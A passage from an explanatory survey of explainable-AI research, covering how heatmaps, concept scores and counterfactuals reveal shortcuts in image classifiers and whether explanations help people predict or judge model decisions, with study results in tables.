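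This is good evidence that the adjustments help people estimate values, but weaker evidence that they help people understand the model, because participants estimated the true value, not the model's prediction. Some of the added confidence may also be unjustified. In an earlier study, one of 25 participants felt more confident because the adjusted prices were close together, but all the adjustments came from the same model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. In interviews, one of five property professionals objected that the houses in the intermediate steps have no real market price.

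The order of the steps would matter more for a yes-or-no decision than for the amounts the method predicts. Suppose the bank starts from the average applicant, whose score is 1.0, and changes income, debt and time in the job to the refused applicant's values, in that order. The score falls to 0.5, then 0, then −0.8, so the decision flips when time in the job changes. If the bank instead changes time in the job first and income second, the score falls to 0.2 and then −0.3, so the decision flips when income changes.

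## Finding out that a model relies on a shortcut

Someone checking a classifier before a hospital buys it cares less about any single decision than about whether the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the tag a hospital puts on its X-rays. Accuracy tests often miss shortcuts because the test images tend to come from the same sources as the training images and contain the same cue.

Explanations have a reputation for revealing shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Yet in other studies, people struggled to find such faults with the same kinds of explanation. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) attribute these conflicting results to differences in what the auditor already knows. In the successful cases, people usually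 knew or suspected beforehand which cue the model was using.

An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a hospital's tag in X-rays hardly needs an explanation, because they can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how often the model's answer changes. An explanation that pointed to the tag would be far more useful to an auditor with no suspicions, who wouldn't know what to paste.

### Planted shortcuts

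Adebayo and colleagues tested both situations with shortcuts they had planted. They used X-rays of hands, which radiologists read to judge a child's stage of growth, as well as X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment they added a cue to the training images of one class. One cue was the hospital tag "MGH", which they put on the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. The others were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

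To check whether a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers took images that it placed in other classes, added the cue and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They classed the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched, whatever the cue or class. They could then compare heatmaps from the two kinds of network, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high.

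| Maps compared, for hand X-rays | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut network and sound network, on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

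The heatmaps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but only somewhat less when the network ignored it. The false alarms were worse for the dog photographs, where the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the network that ignored the tag and 0.71 for the one that relied on it, so the heatmap marked the tag more clearly when the tag didn't matter. The tag's sharp edges may be part of the reason, since some of these methods trace outlines even in untrained networks.

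An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged X-rays. For these, Guided Backpropagation drew similar maps for both networks. The other methods' maps differed more, but an auditor with only one network couldn't make that comparison. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown shortcut. Their scenario is harsh, because an auditor who sampled X-rays from the same hospital would soon come across some with tags. The blurred background is more worrying, because all four methods struggled with it even when the researchers knew what to look for.

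### Concepts and training examples

The study also covered concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on something that the user can name. In the method that Adebayo and colleagues used, TCAV, the user collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag. A simple classifier then learns to separate these from other images by their positions in the network's latent space. Its weights give a direction *v* that leads towards the concept, and for an image at position *h*,

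sensitivity = ∇f(h) · v

where *f* is the score of the class. A positive value means that moving the image towards "tagged" raises that score.

Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes, though not the blur, and caused fewer false alarms than heatmaps. But users have to think of the concept themselves. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the shortcut network's scores were statistically indistinguishable from the sound network's.

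Influential examples have a similar limitation. When the network relies on the tag, more of the top-ranked training images for a tagged X-ray carry it too. But the auditor still has to choose a tagged X-ray and notice what the results share. Otherwise the ranking may even be reassuring, because all the tagged training images belong to the same class and the network seems to be comparing one young child's hand with others.

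### Auditors with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
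|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both a warning and concept scores tended to reject the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues take this as evidence that none of the explanations works when the shortcut is unknown. The median ratings support a slightly milder conclusion, because even without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two the same. These explanations raised some doubt, but a median rating of 3 probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the model. People who saw influential examples gave both models the same middling rating.

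*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations of finished models may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this.

### A cue that is missing from the picture

Sometimes the cue isn't in the image the auditor is looking at. Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep but left the test photographs unchanged. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep. It could not have marked the cause, which was the absence of the square.

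Their solution is to draw the heatmap on the training images instead:

1. Rank the training images by *S*, the cosine of gradients between each one and the test image.
2. For each of the top images, compute how *S* would change if each pixel changed slightly.
3. Smooth the result with SmoothGrad and display it as a heatmap.

The heatmap is ∂S/∂x, where *x* is the training image. It shows which parts of the training image matter to the decision on a test image, so the same training image can produce different maps for different test images. For a training image of a person and a dog, the map highlighted whichever of the two the test image showed.

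For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with red squares, and the heatmaps highlighted the squares. An auditor could have used this method to find the shortcut from a wrong answer, without already suspecting it. However, the auditor would need access to the training images, and the method would probably work less well for a cue like blur, which has no clear location.

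Bacha and George also checked whether the marked pixels matter. They kept only some of the pixels in an influential image, replaced the rest with an average value, and trained the network on the result for one step. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08.

Another of their experiments is less conclusive. They put a patch on a growing share of the dogs in a training set until the network mistook patched ships for dogs. As the share rose, the maps concentrated more on the patch, but part of that increase could have occurred because more patched dogs were available to appear among the top images. The comparison with Grad-CAM also leaves out counterfactuals, which might have revealed the missing square by adding it to the sheep.

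### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 relied on shortcuts that nobody had planted. They trained the networks in the same way as several recent papers that had reported high accuracy. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections was therefore perfectly correlated with the diagnosis.

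The networks did well on new X-rays from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues drew heatmaps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative training images. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body. They also marked the edges of the image and the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

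DeGrave and colleagues also trained a pair of image generators to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed how opaque the lungs looked, which is a real sign of the disease, but also added or removed the letters and altered the borders. They learned the differences between the collections without using the classifiers, so a change to a feature didn't prove that the classifiers relied on it. However, the classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so the changes must have included much of what the classifiers used.

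The most direct evidence came from editing images by hand. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random swaps of patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners of the same image raised the odds by a factor of about 700.

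This order of work is a good example for other audits. The researchers used the heatmaps to choose which cues to test, then used the edits to check whether those cues mattered. It also helped that they had reason to be suspicious from the start, since the two collections came from such different places and an earlier study had found that a pneumonia network could learn from text on X-rays.

Testing a network on X-rays from another hospital is not enough to rule out a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex even in X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. If more men than women have the disease the network is meant to detect at both hospitals, it could use sex as a cue and still do well at both.

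Other researchers have since looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses a separate network to detect each kind of shortcut. If a network can distinguish positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains the kind of shortcut that network detects. COVIDx, an early public dataset put together by computer scientists, had shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast, while three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. Heatmaps had trouble with cues like sharpness in the tests with planted shortcuts. However, this method can only find kinds of shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

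### Counterfactual images read by physicians

Generated counterfactuals let an auditor see a cue change instead of guessing the cue from its location in the image. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues trained each classifier, then used it to guide the training of an image generator so that the generator's internal settings would capture the features that affected the classifier's output. They changed one setting at a time and kept the settings that most often moved the output by more than 0.15. A panel of physicians, engineers and social scientists then looked at the altered images and tried to name what had changed.

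The panel examined classifiers for eight tasks, using photographs of the retina and outer eye, and chest X-rays. Some of the changes were familiar signs of disease, such as the spokes of a cataract, but others were not. Thicker eyeliner made one classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin from a photograph of the eye. Low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age, and the same change also made the classifier more likely to predict that the patient was female. In chest X-rays, darker images raised the probability of "abnormal". The panel suspected that this was because of portable machines, which hospitals often use for sicker patients and which produce images of more variable quality.

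A heatmap could have marked the edge of the eyelid in the haemoglobin photographs, but the user would still have had to work out that the cue was eyeliner. The counterfactuals made this visible without anyone having to suspect it beforehand. However, the experts sometimes saw a change that they could not describe or explain. The method also needs a lot of training data and works best with standardized images, so it may not work well on ordinary clinical photographs, in which backgrounds and camera angles vary.

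Also in 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. For each photograph, a generator made one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, guards against mistaking the generator's artifacts for features that the classifier uses. Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and noted every difference they saw.

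Across thousands of images, the most common difference was darker pigmentation in the mole, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. The classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin's texture and the photograph's colour balance. According to *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), an article from the Stanford University research institute HAI, some relied on the amount of hair around the mole. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and co-author of the audit, suggested that a training set might have happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin.

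These audits are more thorough than a look at a few heatmaps, but nobody knows how many shortcuts they missed. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, the auditors had no planted cues to check their results against. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues also point out that how often a difference appears in their records depends partly on how easily dermatologists can see it. Dermatologists could miss a faint change in the image that has a large effect on the classifier.

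### From finding a shortcut to removing it

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared ways of correcting a model that has learned a shortcut. They deliberately made the conditions difficult by using little data and a cue that almost always accompanied the right answer in both the training and validation images.

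Most of the correction methods need group labels, which record each image's class and whether it contains the cue. The sheep and cows would form four groups, and the most useful would be the sheep without red squares. One method retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. Someone must therefore find the shortcut and label the images for it before using these methods.

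SpRAy, an automated alternative, sorts heatmaps from many images into clusters, which can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. If the heatmaps in one cluster of horse photographs all mark a copyright tag in the corner, the network probably recognizes those horses differently from the rest. But Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy performed poorly when the cue was complex or when very few images lacked it.

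Methods that use explanations generally corrected the models better than those that don't. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds counterfactual images to the training data and doesn't need group labels. Bender helped to develop this method, so a comparison by another team would be useful. People or some other reliable source must still supply the right answers for the new images. If a counterfactual removes the red square and the network changes its answer to "cow", the correction works only if the image is labelled "sheep" in the training data.

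It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. If only two sheep in the validation set lack the square, the accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage made choosing between corrected models or tuning their settings unreliable.

### Why a faithful explanation is not enough

Even an explanation that correctly reports every cue in a model doesn't say which of them are shortcuts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make the underlying argument about models that scientists use to study nature:

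1. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world.
2. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes.
3. A model can predict outcomes well without working in the way that the world produces them. It may use something that merely accompanies the cause.
4. Neither reliability nor faithfulness takes the actual workings of the world into account, so raising either standard can't show whether the model has captured them.
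5. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or experiments on the thing itself.

The low-haemoglobin classifier illustrates this argument. The same set of counterfactuals showed that eyeliner affected the classifier's estimate and that less prominent blood vessels in the white of the eye raised it. The panel accepted the blood vessels and rejected the eyeliner because of what its members knew about anaemia and make-up, and a better image generator could not have replaced that knowledge.

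Testing a model on new data can reveal a shortcut, as it did when the COVID-19 networks failed in Spain. But new data is also evidence from outside the model and its explanation, and the test misses a cue that works in both places, such as the patient's sex. Recognizing that a red square on a photograph of a sheep is a shortcut takes outside knowledge so ordinary that people may not notice they are using it, while recognizing the same about the position of a patient's shoulders takes a radiologist's knowledge.

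In the study with 200 participants, people who had been warned about shortcuts still didn't reject the faulty model when they saw only heatmaps or influential examples. As well as the warning, they needed an explanation that made the cue easy to recognize.

Sometimes even experts don't know enough to tell whether a model is relying on a shortcut. Lang and colleagues found that a paler eyelid margin made one classifier more likely to predict poorly controlled blood sugar. The panel thought the paleness might be a subtle sign of changes in the eyelid's oil glands, which are more often diseased in people with diabetes. The link could also be an accident of the dataset, and finding out would take a study of patients.

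## Predicting what the model will do on a new case

An auditor may discover that a classifier uses a hospital's tag and still be unable to predict its decision on the next X-ray. People who work with a model every day often need to predict its decisions more than they need to know which features it uses. A loan officer who can predict a lending model's decisions can tell applicants what to expect, and will notice when the model does something odd.

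Many researchers define understanding a model as being able to predict its output. This is a stricter standard than asking people whether they like an explanation, because a wrong prediction counts as a failure however clear the explanation seemed. One common test is forward simulation, in which a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. The other is counterfactual simulation, in which the person sees an input and the model's output on it, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

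In the bank's model, importance scores can make it easy to predict the decision on a new case. The refused applicant's income was 10 thousand below average, which scored −0.5, and their time in the job was 4 years below average, which scored −0.8. The average applicant has a score of 1.0. Suppose the next applicant has an income of 60, an average debt of 10 and 2 years in the job. An officer who assumes that the scores grow in proportion would add 0.5 for income and subtract 0.6 for time in the job, for a total of 0.9. The model computes the same total, so the officer correctly predicts an approval. This method works because the model is a weighted sum. For more complex models, researchers need experiments to find out whether explanations help people predict decisions.

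### A fair test

A careless experiment can make almost any explanation look useful. If a model is right 83% of the time, a participant who ignores the model and gives the true answer will match the model's output 83% of the time. Some explanations also reveal the output. LIME, for example, usually comes with the probability the model assigned to its answer.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their experiment to avoid both problems. They used equal numbers of right and wrong model decisions, so someone who always gave the true answer would match the model only half the time. They also never asked people to predict the output for an input whose explanation they had seen. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's decisions and predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted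 the same new cases again. Any improvement should therefore come from the explanations and not the examples, although some could come from practice.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 answers about two tasks: judging whether a film review was positive and whether a person earned more than $50,000. Besides LIME and prototypes, the experiment included Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision, such as the presence of a certain word. It also included a boundary method, which showed a counterfactual and the steps leading to it. The last group saw all four kinds together.

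| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Film reviews | Income table | New inputs | Altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Boundary examples | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The first two columns and the last two group the same answers in different ways. Before seeing explanations, people predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on the reviews and 71% on the income data. Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME's on the income data and the prototypes' on altered inputs. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The margins of error were also wide, at plus or minus 8 to 13 points, so useful gains from the other methods could have gone undetected.

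In one of the failures, the model had judged a review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as its rule. The altered version replaced that word with "teary", and the model's answer became negative. The rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it didn't help predict the answer for the altered review. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to distinguish what is sufficient for a decision from what is necessary for it.

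*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) reports that LIME also brought a significant improvement in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022). It also notes that the 2022 study's test with altered inputs used an artificial problem with only two variables.

### Heatmaps on photographs

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people to predict whether a network would recognize a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Beside each photograph, participants saw 12 training images close to it in the latent space, with the network's successes and failures marked. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of those training images, but not of the photograph itself.

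People with heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others. The difference was just significant, but it amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Everyone saw similar examples, so the result shows what heatmaps add to examples, not which kind of explanation is better by itself. It also suggests that people who see only a dozen similar images, with the network's results, do little better than guessing. The heatmaps did help people notice some of the features that the network responds to, but that doesn't tell them whether a feature will be enough to determine the result for the next photograph.

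Im and colleagues gave two tasks to people with machine learning experience. In one, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to classify a photograph correctly. Both networks were supposed to detect buses and trains, but one had learned from mislabelled photographs of cars, vans and trucks. In the other, participants predicted whether a network would change its answer after part of the photograph was blurred. Some saw heatmaps only while studying examples, and others saw them throughout.

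Im and colleagues also used hand-made rules to draw ideal heatmaps, meant to show roughly the most that any heatmap could achieve. Most images with the same correct answer got much the same pattern of highlights.

| Heatmap | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
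| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Ideal, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Ideal, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

After correction for the number of comparisons, no heatmap, not even the ideal one, made a significant difference. The study was small, with margins of about 10 points either way, so it doesn't show that heatmaps are useless. But it casts doubt on whether better heatmaps alone would solve the problem, because people interpreted even the simple, ideal ones in very different ways.

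Heatmaps may also have distracted people from an easy pattern. When the network had detected no bus or train in a photograph, blurring never changed its output. When describing the network, 83% of the people without heatmaps mentioned this pattern, compared with 13% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. One participant with Grad-CAM concluded instead that the network had trouble with vehicles seen at an angle.

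### Rules and pairs of examples

In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), 45 people imagined that they had diabetes and received advice from a fictional system about their insulin dose. One group saw rules giving the threshold at which the advice would have changed. A rule might advise a lower dose below 10 degrees and a normal one above 30. Such a rule is close to a counterfactual but covers a range of values. A second group saw two past situations, one on each side of the decision boundary, and a third saw no explanation.

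After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. The rules helped them name the factor, but neither the rules nor the examples made them significantly better at predicting the advice.

The rules contained the thresholds that people needed, but participants had to remember them from practice, and many said afterwards that they found it hard to apply what they had learned to new situations. The advice may also have been too easy to predict, because people without explanations already named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Van der Waa and colleagues add that the examples might have worked better with more practice, since people need time to infer a boundary from cases on either side of it.

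### Does a more correct heatmap help?

Researchers usually assume that people learn more from a heatmap if it describes the model more accurately. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. The researchers used a simulated classifier so that they knew what a correct heatmap would show. Each input was a wandering line to which they had added a peak for class A or a dip for class B, but the line had other peaks and dips of about the same size. A correct heatmap highlighted the added peak or dip. The researchers made less correct versions by shifting the highlight sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place.

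Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more. The heatmap showed where to look, but they had to discover that the direction of the bump mattered.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and guessing would have given 50%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. So a method that scores modestly better than another on a faithfulness measure may be no more useful to users if both methods' heatmaps are already good enough, or if both are too poor to help.

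With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while many others stayed near chance, a split the averages don't show. Of those 23, only 12 correctly described what distinguished the classes. Nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. People who can predict a model's decisions therefore can't always say how it works, so prediction only partly measures understanding.

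### How people reason with importance scores

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) investigates why scores help some people and not others. First, 20 students thought aloud as they predicted a model's decisions about tables with five features, such as a wine's alcohol and acidity. Some saw signed scores, which showed whether each feature counted for or against a class. Others saw only the scores that supported the model's decision, without a direction.

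Everyone with signed scores added up the bars on each side. Among people with unsigned scores, some worked out the missing directions from earlier cases and then added the scores. Others looked for past cases with similar values on the highest-scoring features. A few looked only at the pattern of scores, reasoning, for example, that a wine belonged to one class whenever its acidity mattered more than its alcohol. Ignoring the values is a mistake because the same score can come from a high value or a low one.

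In the main study, which tested 335 people online, results varied between datasets but generally favoured explanations. People who saw signed scores during the test did significantly better than those who had never seen scores, and marginally better than those who saw unsigned scores. This is weak evidence of understanding, since people could largely work out the answer by adding up the signed scores. In the trials that showed no scores, which are more informative, people who had practised with either kind of score still did better than those who had practised without.

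Bin Rawshan and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model of each approach to every participant's answers. When signed scores were no longer visible, only 32% to 65% of people, depending on the dataset, seemed to keep adding up contributions from memory. The rest seemed to rely on a few features that had separated the classes in earlier cases. With unsigned scores in view, 22% to 35% seemed to ignore them. These figures depend on how well the fitted models represent people's reasoning. The study excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so scores may be harder for the general public to use than the results suggest.

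In the loan example, the other refused applicant, with an income of 60 and a debt of 25, had signed scores of +0.5 for income, −1.5 for debt and −0.8 for time in the job. If the bank showed only the scores that support the refusal, without their signs, the officer would see 1.5 and 0.8 and would not learn that a high income helps an applicant. Grad-CAM also removes evidence against a class.

### Foreseeing an agent's failures

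Prototypes can also help people predict a system that acts repeatedly. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) studied an agent that had learned to drive in a racing game by trial and error. Their method selected one real scene from the agent's experience to represent each action, such as braking or turning left. The agent then chose its actions by comparing the current scene with these prototypes.

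Twenty-five people saw the prototypes, while another 25 were told only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups rated how safely the car would drive in 20 scenes. The car drove safely in ten ordinary scenes, and the groups gave these similar ratings. It failed in the other ten, which contained new types of road and red obstacles. People who had seen the prototypes gave these scenes lower safety ratings, while the other group tended to overestimate the car's safety.

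The prototypes probably showed people what the agent was used to, which made the obstacles stand out as unfamiliar. This is useful, but every ordinary scene in the test was safe and every unfamiliar one ended in failure, so someone who distrusted anything new would have scored perfectly. Adding scenes in which the agent coped with something new would test whether people had learned its limits. Vamshi and Yang also report no significance test for the difference between the groups.

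### Feeling that one understands

The evidence suggests that people cannot tell which explanations helped them, so researchers cannot replace these experiments with a questionnaire. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, which is consistent with no relationship.

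In van der Waa and colleagues' study, people who saw rules felt they understood the system better than people who saw no explanation, but they predicted it no better. Across all participants, the correlation between how well people felt they understood the system and how often they predicted it correctly was −0.007. Baer and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations, from 0.28 to 0.43, among people with fully correct heatmaps, and mostly near-zero correlations in the other groups. In the two groups with the least correct heatmaps, about 40% of people still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though their predictions were close to guesses. Users of a real model can't tell how correct their heatmap is, so they can't tell whether to trust their sense of understanding.

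### Which explanations people prefer

This matters when reading preference surveys. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) showed 455 people an input, the model's answer and two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. The six explanation styles included similar examples, which the researchers found by comparing inputs in the latent space. The table shows the share of comparisons each style won. It leaves out styles where the researchers could not easily adapt them to the data.

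| Style | Photographs | Tweets | Spoken words | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Gradient map | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

People preferred similar examples for every kind of data except the tweets, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that heatmaps were less popular partly because they marked things that people thought irrelevant, such as the sky around an aeroplane or a silent part of a recording. But if the network did recognize aeroplanes by the sky, that heatmap was the more informative explanation. The survey measured only people's preferences and didn't test whether they could predict the model's decisions.

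Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, gave 24 people heatmaps, concept scores and prototypes for photographs of birds. Participants compared four ways of presenting each kind of explanation: a fixed picture, a slider that hid less important parts, labels that appeared under the cursor, and an editor for changing the bird's features and watching the explanation change. They weren't asked which of the three kinds was best. People preferred the labels to both the fixed picture and the editor, and half found the editor overwhelming.

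Yet the editor cleared up some misunderstandings. The fixed version of the concept scores confused sixteen people, and six of them came to read it more accurately after changing the bird and watching the result. In 61 of 72 trials with the editor, people changed one feature at a time and restored it before trying the next. The study used mock-ups, and according to the supplementary material of Panigrahi (2025), the model had classified every photograph correctly with more than 99% confidence. People's preferences might differ for cases that the model gets wrong.

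### Tables, text and images

The type of data probably explains much of the disagreement between these results. Every case in a table has the same few columns, so a person can apply what they learn from one applicant's score for debt to the next applicant, at least if the model behaves similarly for both. This may be why LIME's clearest gain came on the income table.

Film reviews mostly use different words from one another, so the word scores from one review are less useful for predicting the model's decision on the next. The scores are still easy to judge because readers already know that "funny" is positive. People may like LIME on text because it confirms what they expected. Similar examples are less appealing for text because texts that are close in the latent space can look unrelated to a reader.

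People can see at a glance that the aeroplanes in two photographs are alike, and even without medical training they can see that two heartbeat traces have the same shape. But to predict the network's next decision, they would need to know which property it used, and neither similar examples nor heatmaps show that.

Hase and Bansal measured both how people rated explanations and how well they predicted the model's output. LIME received the highest average rating for both the income table (5.4 out of 7) and the film reviews (4.8), but it improved predictions by 11 percentage points on the table and by only 1 on the reviews. No experiment described here measured both preference and prediction for similar examples and heatmaps on the same photographs.

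## Telling a right decision from a wrong one

People who can predict a model's next decision still don't know whether that decision will be right. Both right and wrong decisions have importance scores, neighbours and counterfactuals. An explanation helps a user catch a mistake only if explanations of wrong decisions look different from those of right ones and the user notices the difference.

Confirmation bias makes it harder to tell a right decision from a wrong one. People tend to look for evidence that supports an answer they have already seen, and an explanation gives them some, so they can come to rely on the model too much.

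### More trust or better judgment

Suppose a model is right in a share *p* of cases. A user accepts a share *a* of its right outputs and a share *b* of its wrong ones. If rejecting a wrong output counts as a correct judgment, then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Suppose the bank's model is right 80% of the time, and a loan officer accepts 70% of its right decisions and 50% of its wrong ones. The officer's accuracy is 66%. If an explanation only makes the officer more trusting, raising both shares by 10 points, accuracy rises to 72%, even though the officer now accepts 60% of the model's mistakes.

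In general, if both shares rise by *d*, accuracy changes by (2p − 1) × d. Extra trust raises accuracy if the model is right more than half the time and lowers it if the model is right less than half the time. The same explanation can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how many wrong outputs the researchers include in their test. The difference *a* − *b* is a better measure of whether people can tell right decisions from wrong ones, because it doesn't depend on that choice.

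### Three neighbours or a heatmap

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. About half judged everyday photographs from ImageNet, and the rest judged photographs of dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's label, its confidence, a short definition of the label and three random training images of that class. Most also saw one kind of explanation.

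One group saw Grad-CAM maps. Another saw maps from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class score highest. A third saw the three training images of the predicted class that were nearest in the latent space. As a control, a fourth group saw heatmaps from a separate program that marks the main object in a picture without using the classifier.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
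|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the control heatmap, which ignored the classifier. Grad-CAM was no better than the control, so users probably learned little from it about how the classifier had decided.

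On the dog images, people shown neighbours or Extremal Perturbation heatmaps did significantly worse than people shown no explanation. But two thirds of the test images had wrong labels. A third were ordinary photographs that the network had misclassified, and another third were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered slightly to cause such errors. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on the dogs. Every explanation except the control heatmap tended to make people accept more labels, which lowers the score when most labels are wrong.

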